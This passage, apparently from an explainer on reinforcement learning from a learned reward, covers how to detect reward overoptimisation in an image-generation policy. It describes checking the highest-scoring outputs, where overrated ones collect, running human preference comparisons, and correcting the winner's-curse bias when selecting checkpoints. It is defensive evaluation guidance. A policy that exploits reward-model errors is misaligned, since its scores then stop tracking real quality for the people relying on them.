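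Finally, someone should look at the highest-scoring outputs, because overrated ones collect there. In the bell-curve example, the average error is 0 across all candidates but 1.5 among those that score 3. One useful test is to have people compare the current policy's top-scoring candidate for each prompt with one from the middle of the ranking. If they no longer prefer the top one, higher scores no longer indicate better images, even if the policy as a whole still beats the original model.

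These checks can also identify the best checkpoint, but when several noisy comparisons are used to choose it, the winner's score overstates its quality. If five equally good checkpoints each had an independent standard error of 1.25 points, the best would appear about 1.5 points better than it is. The developer should compare the chosen checkpoint with the original model again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.
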